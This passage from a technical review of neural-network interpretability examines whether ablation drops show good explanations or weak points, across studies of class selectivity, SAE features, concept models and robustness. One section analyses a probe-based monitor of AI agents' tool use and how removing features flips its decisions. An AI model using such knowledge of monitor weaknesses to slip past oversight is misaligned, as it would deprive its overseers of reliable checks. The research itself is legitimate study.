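A network could satisfy the regulariser by spreading its selectivity across combinations of units. Suppose one unit has an average activity of 0.6 on dogs and 0.4 on cats, and another has 0.4 on dogs and 0.6 on cats. Each has a selectivity of only 0.2. But three times the first unit minus twice the second is perfectly selective, with an average of 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. A linear readout could use this direction as easily as a dedicated dog unit.

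Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether regularisation had only moved selectivity to new directions. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how far two representations differ while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If selectivity had only moved, a regularised network should have been as close to an ordinary network as to another regularised one. It was further from the ordinary network at every setting except the weakest one in ResNet18.

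The representations could have differed for reasons unrelated to selectivity, so they also searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest average selectivity. The best set they found became less selective as the regulariser got stronger, which suggests that much of the selectivity had really gone.

However, this maximum barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, so strongly selective directions were still available close to the output. This makes the case against selective *directions* much weaker in those layers, though the case against selective *units* still holds.

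### Selective units early in training

These results left it unclear why networks learn selective units at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, using ResNet-50, a larger network, trained on the full ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers.

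They then applied the regulariser to those layers at a strength of α = −20. Accuracy was lower throughout training if they switched it on at the start, but hardly changed if they waited even one epoch. The researchers speculate that selective units provide a crude shortcut while the network is still almost linear, and that later training makes them largely unnecessary.

The result partly addresses the complaint that Leavitt and Morcos tested only small networks. It also qualifies their conclusion, because a unit that a trained network doesn't need may have been important during training. In the earlier layers, removing random units did more damage than removing the most selective ones, but in the last group of layers the reverse was true.

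### Diffuse redundancy

If information lies in populations of units, it may not matter much which units a researcher samples. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* tests this on 30 image models by training a new linear probe on randomly chosen neurons from a layer and comparing it with a probe trained on the whole layer. It measures redundancy as the largest share of neurons that one can discard at random while keeping, on average, a chosen fraction of the full accuracy.

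In ResNet50, a random 20% of the neurons in the layer before the output came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. For three of the models, these are the shares of neurons that one could discard while keeping 90% of the full accuracy:

| Model | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
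| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The size of the sample needed depends on the task. About 200 of ResNet50's neurons are enough for CIFAR-10, but telling flowers apart takes about 1,600. Redundancy also requires a wide enough layer. In versions of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, a probe needed more than 90% of the layer to come close to the accuracy it reached with all of it.

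Dropout at rates from 10% to 80% and a penalty on correlated neurons were both designed to spread information out, but they left the redundancy almost unchanged. However, probes trained on random neurons did better than probes trained on the same number of random mixtures of neurons, which suggests that individual neurons are not completely interchangeable with arbitrary directions.

Each subset got a new probe, so these results don't show that a readout trained on the full layer could lose 80% of its neurons without harm. Even with retraining, the lost accuracy came mostly from a few classes, so accuracy on a particular class can fall a lot when the average falls only a little.

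Recent work on text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole passages, also finds that redundancy depends on the task, so a layer can look highly redundant simply because the test is easy. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), the first several dimensions of an embedding from an instruction-following model are enough to classify text well, but document retrieval gets steadily worse as dimensions are removed. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), one model's classification performance stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, while its document retrieval was already worse at 1,024.

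### What a claim about a single unit should predict

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that studies of single units often rely on intuition when they should test their claims. A striking picture of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume that it is typical of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the rest of the network works in the same way. Any of these assumptions can be false. For example, a neuron may respond most strongly to images of random static, yet a method that searches for the image that excites it most may produce a plain grey square.

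The claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them doesn't show that they matter. A better prediction is that removing them lowers accuracy, and the strongest version also predicts by how much and on which images. For example, removing a curve-detecting neuron should hurt accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is for curves. If the network relies more on populations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves across many neurons should do more damage than removing single neurons.

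By this standard, the evidence from class selectivity is also incomplete. A curve detector that responds equally to wheels, plates and oranges has low class selectivity, even though a person can easily say what it detects. Networks that work without class-selective units may still need units like this one. Leavitt and Morcos cite work in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones, and similar findings for linguistic features. They also warn that their regulariser results cover only image classifiers.

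### Directions in place of units

Later researchers have run versions of the test with directions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment information in a range of language models. Removing it while a model classified film-review sentences reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. If guessing scores 50%, a model that scored 90% would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the loss, because the model also stores a summary of the sentiment there.

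That apparent advantage over the sentiment neuron, whose removal lowered performance by less than a point, rests on an unfair comparison. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained their classifier, while the newer study left the language model unchanged.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction for positive versus negative emotion made three language models worse at detecting sentiment, while removing random directions lowered their scores by at most 0.88 points. The random directions had the same length as the emotion direction, but length doesn't affect this kind of removal. The amount of the model's activity along the direction does matter, and a random direction usually has very little. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that carry as much activity as the emotion direction.

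*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a reason why directions may succeed where units fail. It describes a language model with a readable unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing the unit barely changed the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends removing the whole direction to eliminate every copy at once.

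Even better-chosen features aren't always necessary for a model to do its task. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), SAE features in GPT-2 responded to particular names in a task where one named person gives something to another. On prompts where a given name was the answer, removing that name's feature narrowed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by 0.67. The average gap had been 3.71, so the model usually still chose correctly. With fifteen of these features removed, it was still right on 98% of prompts. This doesn't necessarily show extreme redundancy, because each feature mattered only for its own name, so most of the fifteen were probably irrelevant to any given prompt.

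### Single neurons in recent language models

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) provides the newest evidence against ranking single neurons. In a model with 250,880 neurons, removing one changed the loss on written-out reasoning by a median of 0.000024. Changes the size of a rounding error moved the loss by about 0.0001, so the typical effect of removing a neuron was too small to measure. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059, which is close to chance. A full ranking of neurons is therefore almost meaningless, at least for this model and task. There could still be a few exceptional neurons, since a median or a correlation across all neurons wouldn't reveal them.

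Arora and colleagues offer the best defense of neurons. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". When they left about 200 neurons intact and fixed the rest at their average values, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost unchanged. Removing only those 200 or so neurons almost eliminated the preference.

Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when their units were the numbers that each block of neurons sends to the rest of the model, rather than the neurons' own activations. Some earlier pessimism about units may therefore have come from using the wrong ones.

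Arora and colleagues also found a neuron that helps the model get from a state to its capital. They tested it on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the strength of this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Still, they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

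Small groups of neurons can also be quite specialised. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models, and for each task selects the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Removing neurons chosen for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason.

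This is evidence against the idea that information is spread evenly over all neurons. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a unit's responses are a poor guide to its importance, because the researchers, like Arora and colleagues, selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) challenges the narrower claim more directly. It identifies "Rosetta neurons" by matching neurons across two separately trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Setting Pythia's 2,672 Rosetta neurons to zero made it much worse at predicting text than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. A neuron's behavior can therefore indicate how much it matters, although zero ablation may exaggerate the difference if Rosetta neurons are usually more active. But these neurons make up about 7% of Pythia's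 neurons, and removing them together reveals little about how much any one of them matters.

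## Whether a large drop under ablation shows a good explanation or a weak point

Suppose removing ten features from a classifier halves its accuracy, while removing ten random ones changes nothing. The classifier clearly depends on those ten features. Someone who thinks concentration makes networks easier to interpret would therefore call them the explanation, while someone who thinks it makes networks fragile would call them a weak point. Both views predict the result, so it can't be evidence for one over the other.

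In a linear readout, the drop adds almost no separate evidence, because the gap between the targeted and random ablation curves can give the same information as the Gini coefficient. When it does, ablation only confirms that the readout is concentrated, which both sides already accept.

### Tests that could separate the two views

The two views differ in what they predict about other experiments:

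| Test | If the features are a good explanation | If the features are a weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Name the features and use the names to predict behaviour on new inputs | The predictions are accurate | No prediction |
| Expose the system to ordinary damage, such as noisy inputs or rounded weights | No prediction | Accuracy falls more than in a less concentrated system that is equally accurate |
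| Remove the features and retrain the readout | Either result is possible | Accuracy stays low |

Retraining is the hardest of these to interpret. If accuracy recovers, the same information was available elsewhere, so the weakness was only in the readout and is easy to repair. BERT's two outlier dimensions were a similarly repairable weak point. Recovery is less of a problem for the explanation, which can still correctly describe how the original readout made its predictions. But it does show that those features are not the only place where the network represents the answer.

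Both views can also be right. A feature might have an accurate name and still be a weak point. The system would then do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### Ten features out of 6,144

Dokme and Vishwanath express both views in their video study. They say that training concentrated the probe's predictive signal in "identifiable" features, and they also call this arrangement "efficient, but fragile to targeted ablation".

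The researchers ranked the SAE features by the size of their weights in the action probe, set the top ones to zero and measured accuracy again without retraining. The table compares their standard SAE with the "temporal" one, which they trained to keep the same features active from frame to frame.

| Features removed | Standard SAE, top-ranked | Standard SAE, random | Temporal SAE, top-ranked | Temporal SAE, random |
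|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Removing ten features from the temporal SAE lowered the score by 9.3 points, while removing ten random ones did not change it. Dokme and Vishwanath think the training term creates a small set of steady "anchor" features, which the probe weights heavily. Steady features should be easier for a person to follow than those in the standard SAE, where a feature for a hand pushing an object may appear in one frame, vanish in the next and return two frames later.

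In the table, removing 100 features does less damage than removing ten, even though the 100 include those ten. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute similar reversals in the standard SAE to interactions between positive and negative weights. Suppose two features are active in nearly every clip. One adds 5 points to the score for "pushing" and the other subtracts 5, so they cancel out. If we remove only the second, nearly every clip gets 5 extra points for pushing, and the probe predicts pushing far too often. If we remove both, its predictions return to normal.

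This limits how much of the drop can come from lost information. With the top 100 features removed, the probe still reaches 16.1% using its original weights on the rest. A probe missing only the top ten could match that by ignoring the next 90. So at least 5.2 of the 9.3 lost points come from weights that no longer balance, and retraining should be able to recover them. It might recover more, but Dokme and Vishwanath did not retrain the probe.

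The comparison between SAEs also needs some caution, because the researchers chose the version of each SAE that was most sensitive to ablation for this experiment. They had tried many settings of the training terms that the other SAEs add to the standard one, so those SAEs had more chances to produce a large drop. This may not affect the headline result, because the temporal SAE's starting accuracy of 20.2% matches its accuracy in the paper's main comparison.

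Concentration wasn't necessary for accuracy, either. The most accurate SAE, which was also trained to share features between neighbouring patches within a frame, reached 21.3% and lost only 1.7 points when the researchers removed its top ten features.

The evidence that the concentrated features are easier to understand is weak. On a monosemanticity score that compares a feature's top clips using DINOv2's own activations, the temporal SAE scored 0.337 and the standard one 0.359. A third type, "raster", which encourages similar features in adjacent patches, scored highest, with 0.375 in the main comparison and 0.433 at its best setting. Raster also had the largest drop in accuracy when the researchers removed 500 features, from 19.3% to 8.5%, but they used a different setting for that test, so the two results don't describe the same SAE.

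Another measure slightly favours the temporal SAE over the standard one. For each of the top 50 features, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activated it most and counted how many showed the same action. The average was 1.36 for the standard SAE, 1.60 for the temporal one and 1.74 for raster. These averages are close to the minimum of 1, so most of these features don't correspond to a single action, though they could still represent objects or scenes. The ten features are "identifiable" in that anyone can find them in the dictionary, which doesn't show that they can be interpreted.

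The temporal SAE also describes DINOv2 less completely. It accounted for 32% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 45% for the standard SAE, so its features give a steadier but less faithful picture of the network.

### Counting the drop as a merit

Ranjbar and colleagues treat the same kind of result as a good sign. In their Gated Concept Adapters, small modules read 56 "concept" dimensions from each of a text classifier's 12 layers, and the final prediction uses only those dimensions. The researchers set the ten dimensions that most support a prediction to zero and measured how far the prediction's probability fell. They then subtracted the drop caused by zeroing ten random dimensions. They call the difference the ablation gap and consider a larger gap better because it shows that the prediction uses the concepts a person would inspect. They also warn that the gap does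 not measure whether people can understand those concepts.

The comparison covered five models on AG News, where the task is to identify a news story's topic. Purity measures how closely the concepts match single topics.

| Model | Share of usage in the top ten dimensions | Ablation gap | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter-only control, trained only to classify | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.470 |
| Main concept model | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.510 |
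| Concept model added to a finished classifier | 0.460 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| CB-LLM | 0.321 | 0.309 | 0.820 |
| HI-Concept | 0.998 | 0.830 | 0.427 |

All five classified between 94% and 95.1% of stories correctly, so accuracy gives no hint of how differently they respond to ablation.

The control and the main concept model have a similar design, but the concept model's training includes extra terms, one of which directly rewards using fewer dimensions per example. The concept model's usage is about five times as concentrated as the control's, and its gap is eight times as large, which is what we would expect under either view. But the extra terms also cut redundancy by more than half. The control's gap may be small partly because backup dimensions still supported the prediction after the top ten were removed.

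The pattern reverses on GoEmotions, where the classifier assigns short comments one or more of 28 emotion labels:

| Model | Share of usage in the top ten dimensions | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter-only control, all layers | 0.067 | 0.368 |
| Main concept model, all layers | 0.133 | 0.282 |
| Concept model on a frozen general-purpose encoder | 0.176 | 0.309 |
| Concept model on a frozen encoder trained for this task | 0.297 | 0.464 |
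| Adapter-only control, last layer only | 0.397 | 0.479 |
| Concept model, last layer only | 0.620 | 0.395 |

Across all six models, the gap tends to be larger when usage is more concentrated. But in both pairs that differ mainly in the extra training terms, the less concentrated model has the larger gap. In the main comparison, the gap is 0.368 for the control and 0.282 for the concept model.

Ranjbar and colleagues also varied the strength of those terms. The share of usage in the top ten dimensions rose about 2.5 times, from 0.069 with no extra terms to 0.174 at the strongest setting. Over the same range, the gap fell from 0.330 to 0.292, and it stayed between 0.291 and 0.295 at all four settings that used the terms. On this task, making usage more concentrated did not increase the drop.

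One likely reason is that the usage share comes from activations alone, while the gap also depends on the weights.

The gap also depends on how confident the model was before ablation. GoEmotions models turn a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). For example, ablation might lower the score by 2. If the score was 3, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, a drop of 0.22. If it was 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 0.46. The same contribution looks about twice as important in the less confident model. Comparing changes in the scores themselves would be safer.

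Ranjbar and colleagues tested the names separately. Two language models proposed a name for each concept based on the words and phrases that activated it most, and a third chose between them. Automated auditors then checked 100 names for each of three tasks against the same kind of evidence. The auditors accepted 68% of the names for news topics, 65% for emotions and 62% for toxic comments by the strict standard. One rejected name was "Politics", for a concept whose main evidence included "knee", "points" and "Manchester United".

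The toxic-comment classifier was by far the most concentrated of the three, with 96% of its usage in ten dimensions, but it had the lowest acceptance rate. A difference of a few names in 100 could easily be chance, and the tasks differ in other ways. The audit covered only the concept models, so it can't show whether their extra training made their concepts easier to name than the control's. The auditors judged whether a name fitted the evidence, which is easier than using the name to predict what the model will do next.

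A large drop can be useful even if nobody understands the features, because people can use features that strongly affect the output to control it. Ranjbar and colleagues froze the toxic-comment classifier and learned a multiplier for each concept, along with a small correction to each label's score, to make the classifier less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Swapping one group for another in a comment then changed its toxicity score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms, fell only from 0.708 to 0.698. The method did not use the concepts' names, so the result is evidence that people can use the concepts to control the classifier, not that they understand them.

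### When training produces the drop

HI-Concept has the largest gap in the AG News comparison, but its designers trained it to have one. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a good explanation helps people predict what a model will do. It argues that knowing about a concept doesn't help with this if removing the concept leaves the output unchanged. In the paper's analogy, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so the two are correlated, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent sunburn. A method that looks only for correlations could similarly pick out concepts that don't affect the model's output.

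Their results show that the problem occurs in practice. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to extract concepts from a film-review classifier. The concepts reproduced 85% of the classifier's predictions, but removing one of them changed that figure by only 0.01 points on average.

Concepts that each have a small effect may still cause the output rather than just correlate with it. Readout B, which has ten equal weights, depends on all ten features but still gives the right answer after losing any one of them. Selecting concepts for their large individual effects will favor concentrated explanations even when the model is distributed.

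HI-Concept inserts a small network into the middle of a finished classifier. This network converts the classifier's activations into concepts and then rebuilds the activations from them. One of its training terms is

−Σ |output with the concept set to zero − output with the concept present|

Training rewards concepts whose removal changes the output as much as possible, so the large gap mostly shows that training succeeded. The gap also measures how much the *rebuilt* activations depend on the concepts, and the original classifier might have spread the same information across many directions. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by also training the rebuilt activations to match the originals and to give the same predictions. On film reviews, the predictions agreed with those of one of the original classifiers 88.8% of the time.

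This concentration did not produce concepts that matched the news topics especially well. HI-Concept had 99.8% of its usage in ten dimensions, but its purity was 0.427, slightly below that of the adapter-only control.

CB-LLM had much higher purity, 0.820, with only 32% of its usage in the top ten dimensions. At first sight, this suggests that concepts are clearer when a model is less concentrated. But just as HI-Concept's training produces a large gap, CB-LLM's training produces high purity. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, describe the process:

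1. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class.
2. A separate model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets the score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The classifier learns one neuron per concept by matching the corrected scores, and a final layer with few connections predicts the class from those neurons.

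Suppose "changes in oil prices" is on the list for business. If a story about Iraqi oil exports is labeled "world", the correction step sets its score for that concept to zero, no matter how much of it is about oil prices. The neuron then learns partly to detect oil prices and partly to detect business stories. This raises purity, but it could make the neuron's name less accurate. The correction step also raised accuracy on AG News from 90.1% to 94.5%, perhaps because it gave the concept neurons more information about the labels.

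Human judgements are a better test of the names. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate how well each neuron's name matched the texts that activated it most, and to compare explanations from different models. They report an average rating 1.5 times that of earlier work. Testing whether concentration matters would require the same people to rate concepts from a more concentrated model, such as HI-Concept, as well.

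### A compact monitor and a spread-out one

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use the drop as evidence about a safety monitor. The two researchers, who work at Barclays, studied AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call outside software known as tools. An agent may answer from memory when it should have looked something up. To catch this, Tatsat and Shater trained probes on SAE features to predict, just before each step, whether it requires a tool. They then removed the features that mattered most to each probe, using ten test steps per model:

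| Model | Features removed | Probe decisions changed | Average change in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Tatsat and Shater conclude that the GPT-OSS probe relies on a compact signal and that Gemma spreads the signal more broadly. They report that removing random features had a negligible effect.

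Ten steps are too few to draw a confident conclusion from the number of changed decisions. If the two probes were equally easy to change, five changes would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. The changes in probability are stronger evidence, since removing ten features from the GPT-OSS probe changed the probability about three times as much as removing 200 from the Gemma probe.

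However, the difference may come from how the researchers trained the probes. The GPT-OSS probe had 200 features and used lasso, which penalises the total size of the weights. The Gemma probe had 2,000 features and used elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. Suppose two features are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 2. Lasso penalises putting all the weight on one feature as much as splitting it equally, because 2 + 0 = 1 + 1. The squared penalty is smaller for the split, because 1² + 1² is 2 and 2² + 0² is 4. Two probes trained on the same activations could therefore differ in this way, so the result is weak evidence of how the two language models organise information.

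The compact probe's features are easier to list, but their automatic labels aren't very informative. Labels for the five most important features include "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". Perhaps requests that need a tool often involve numbers. If the labels are right, the probe should wrongly flag requests that are full of numbers but need no tool, which would be easy to test.

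There is also some evidence about how the probes cope with unfamiliar data. Tatsat and Shater applied them, without retraining, to a separate benchmark of tool use. They also compared them with probes trained on the models' raw activations:

| Probe | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, SAE features | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS, raw activations | 81.8% | 84.7% |
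| Gemma, SAE features | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemma, raw activations | 81.0% | 81.9% |

The compact GPT-OSS probe was 6.5 points behind its raw counterpart on familiar data but 2.9 points ahead on the new benchmark. We wouldn't expect this if relying on a few features made the probe fragile. But the result is weak evidence, because the new benchmark may be easier and the researchers used only a limited part of it. Both SAE probes have features that people can inspect, but they were clearly less accurate than the raw probes on familiar data.

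Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that they removed features only from the probe's input. The agent's own decision to call a tool could depend on different features.

### Nine features and a fairer control

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (July 2026) removed features from the language model itself. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In one task, the prompt might pair "produce" and "smell" with the answer "find". When the model then sees a list of words that includes "produce" and "smell", it should answer "find".

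They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across different prompts. They then removed the whole set at the last word of the prompt and added back the SAE's reconstruction error, so only the selected features changed. Accuracy started at 100% because they tested only examples the model had answered correctly.

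Hoang and colleagues used a much stricter random control than the video study, where many of the randomly chosen features were probably inactive. They drew 20 control sets, each the same size as the selected set and matched to it in how often and how strongly its features were active. This also makes it less likely that the drop comes just from switching off features that are nearly always on. Each table cell gives the number of features removed, the accuracy without them and the average accuracy without the matched controls.

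| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5: 95.7% / 98.3% | 5: 65.1% / 95.7% | 4: 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Matching words to answers | 25: 76.5% / 93.4% | 9: 18.4% / 93.6% | 14: 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Applying made-up rules | 78: 71.3% / 94.4% | 22: 47.1% / 95.7% | 20: 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translating words | 27: 89.9% / 98.7% | 14: 72.9% / 98.2% | 16: 66.0% / 97.5% |

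Removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing their controls in all 12 cases. In the clearest example, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched control features left it at 93.6%. This is good evidence that the model's performance depends on these particular features.

A large drop under ablation is much weaker evidence that the model is fragile. All three columns describe the same network, but its accuracy on made-up rules was 71.3% after removing 78 ReLU features and 17.9% after removing 20 Matryoshka features. Gemma's robustness to a noisy prompt or rounded weights can't depend on which dictionary a researcher later uses to describe it. At least some of the difference must therefore come from how each SAE divides up the activations, or from how well the selection method works with each one. The same reasoning applies to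 the video study, where DINOv2 was identical throughout and only the SAEs and probes changed.

Four of the TopK features were in the sets for both copying and word matching. This again fits both views, since a shared feature could be part of a general mechanism worth explaining or a single point of failure for several abilities.

Hoang and colleagues then asked whether each feature has a consistent effect. They removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. If vᵢ is the direction of that change in context i, scaled to a length of 1, the average agreement over n contexts is

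C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

C is 1 when removing the feature always pushes the scores in the same direction, and about 0 when the directions are unrelated. The researchers also looked for more complicated patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions. They selected 239 features, counting repeats, across the four tasks and three SAEs. Only three had effects in a consistent direction, and three had effects confined to a few directions. Of the rest, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns.

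A set of features can therefore be very important to a model even when its members have no simple, fixed effect on the output. That counts against explanations of the form "this feature makes the model output X", but an explanation in which the effect depends on the prompt might still work. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from the prompt should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects would look scattered even if its job were simple. Researchers could test this explanation by using the prompt to predict which word will become less likely when they remove the feature.

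## Whether networks that ablation breaks also fail on damaged inputs

Ablation damages the network by removing only chosen components. Noise in a photograph damages the input instead, and usually changes many activations slightly. An adversarial attack also does this, using a change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that is calculated to make the network give the wrong answer.

A network can be fragile to ablation or to damaged inputs without being fragile to both. For example, if the ten features of readouts A and B are exact copies of each other, the two readouts give the same output for every input, so damage to the input affects them equally. Yet in the earlier ablations, only A failed after losing one feature.

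*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves something similar for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps such as ReLUs. Such a network can be robust to noisy inputs without learning task-specific representations, but robustness to noise in its weights favours them. For example, a tiny network that computes a × b × x outputs 10x if a is 10 and b is 1, and also if both are about 3.16, so a noisy x affects both versions equally. But adding 0.1 to both weights raises the output by 11% in the first version and only 6% in the second.

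### Two predictions about noise

When features aren't copies, concentrating them could plausibly make a network either more robust to noise or less. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, set out both arguments before testing them. Noise may have fewer places to act if a few units hold most of the information about the class, but each disturbance may be diluted if many units share it. Their earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), adds that selectivity and robustness may be unrelated if noise mostly moves activations in directions that selectivity doesn't affect.

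Suppose every feature is 1 for a dog, and we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of dogs that readouts A and B each get wrong.

| Noise in the features | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in all ten | 19% | 6% |
| Independent noise in all except A's top feature | 0.04% | 5% |
| The same noise in all ten | 31% | 31% |

The first row is the dilution argument. If each feature has independent noise of size σ, the relative noise in the output is σ/√N_eff, where N_eff is the effective number of features. That is 0.57σ for A and 0.32σ for B. But concentration helps if the dominant feature is stable, and makes no difference if the damage moves every feature together, as fog might.

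Real features differ in stability. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) examines three image classifiers that make their predictions from scores for thousands of concepts. Most scores moved little when the images were corrupted, but in one classifier the most fragile moved two to three times as far as the rest. Mostly the same concepts were fragile under every type of corruption. Each concept in that classifier comes from a crop of an image. The stable concepts came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones came from thin, blurry slivers. A classifier that relied on ten of the stable concepts could be both very concentrated and hard to disturb.

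### Less selective networks and corrupted images

Leavitt and Morcos used the regulariser from their earlier work to train networks with more or less class selectivity, then tested them on damaged photographs. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The damaged Tiny ImageNet photographs cover 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

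ResNet18's average accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 13.5% with no regularisation to 17% at α = −2, the most accurate of the settings that reduced selectivity. Its accuracy improved on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet20 on 14 of the 19 types in the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Small increases in selectivity had little effect on ResNet18's accuracy, but larger ones lowered it.

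These results favour dilution, but the gain is modest, since even the best ResNet18 got about five in six corrupted images wrong. Lower selectivity can also raise accuracy on clean images, which might account for part of the improvement. In their workshop paper, Leavitt and Morcos therefore divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, lower selectivity still helped ResNet18 on 12 of the 15 corruption types at the highest severity.

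Conversely, training for robustness can lower selectivity. AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of each image, lowered selectivity about as much as regularising at α = −0.1 or −0.2.

### Why attacks reversed the result

Leavitt and Morcos then attacked the same networks with two methods that use the networks' own gradients. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in many smaller steps. The less selective networks did worse under both attacks. Differences in ordinary accuracy hid this pattern when the attacks were very weak, but it became clear as they got stronger.

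Some networks seem robust only because their gradients are a poor guide for building attacks. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this and found that it didn't fully explain the result. Training networks on PGD attacks also raised their selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it more. Selectivity made no clear difference on unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Such photographs are a separate problem from noise and attacks, much like the long lists on which the bracket-counting circuit failed.

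The same network can resist random noise better and attacks worse. If the output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the pixels, only one direction of change affects a given score. A Tiny ImageNet photograph consists of 12,288 numbers, so a random change typically has only about 1/111 of its size along that direction, while an attack can put all of its change there. Greater sensitivity in that direction can therefore hurt a network much more under attack than under random noise. Fog and blur aren't random in this sense, so the calculation is only a rough guide to them.

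Leavitt and Morcos made three measurements to explain the reversal:

- **Sensitivity of the output.** A small change to the image could change the output more in less selective networks.
- **Variability of the gradients.** They measured how strongly each unit responds to small changes in the pixels. In selective networks, this varied more from image to image and usually from unit to unit. A dog unit, for example, might be easy to disturb in photographs of dogs and hard to disturb elsewhere, which would leave an attacker fewer units to exploit in any one image.
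- **Dimensionality.** They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in each layer. Less selective networks used more directions in their early layers, and damage to the image changed their activations along more directions too. Attacks increased this number much more than ordinary corruption did.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that a less selective network gives an attacker more to exploit because its units respond more consistently and its activations can change in more ways. This is plausible, but no experiment varied dimensionality or gradient variability by itself, so either could be a side effect rather than a cause. They also warn that their results cover only convolutional image classifiers.

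### Monosemantic features and wrong labels

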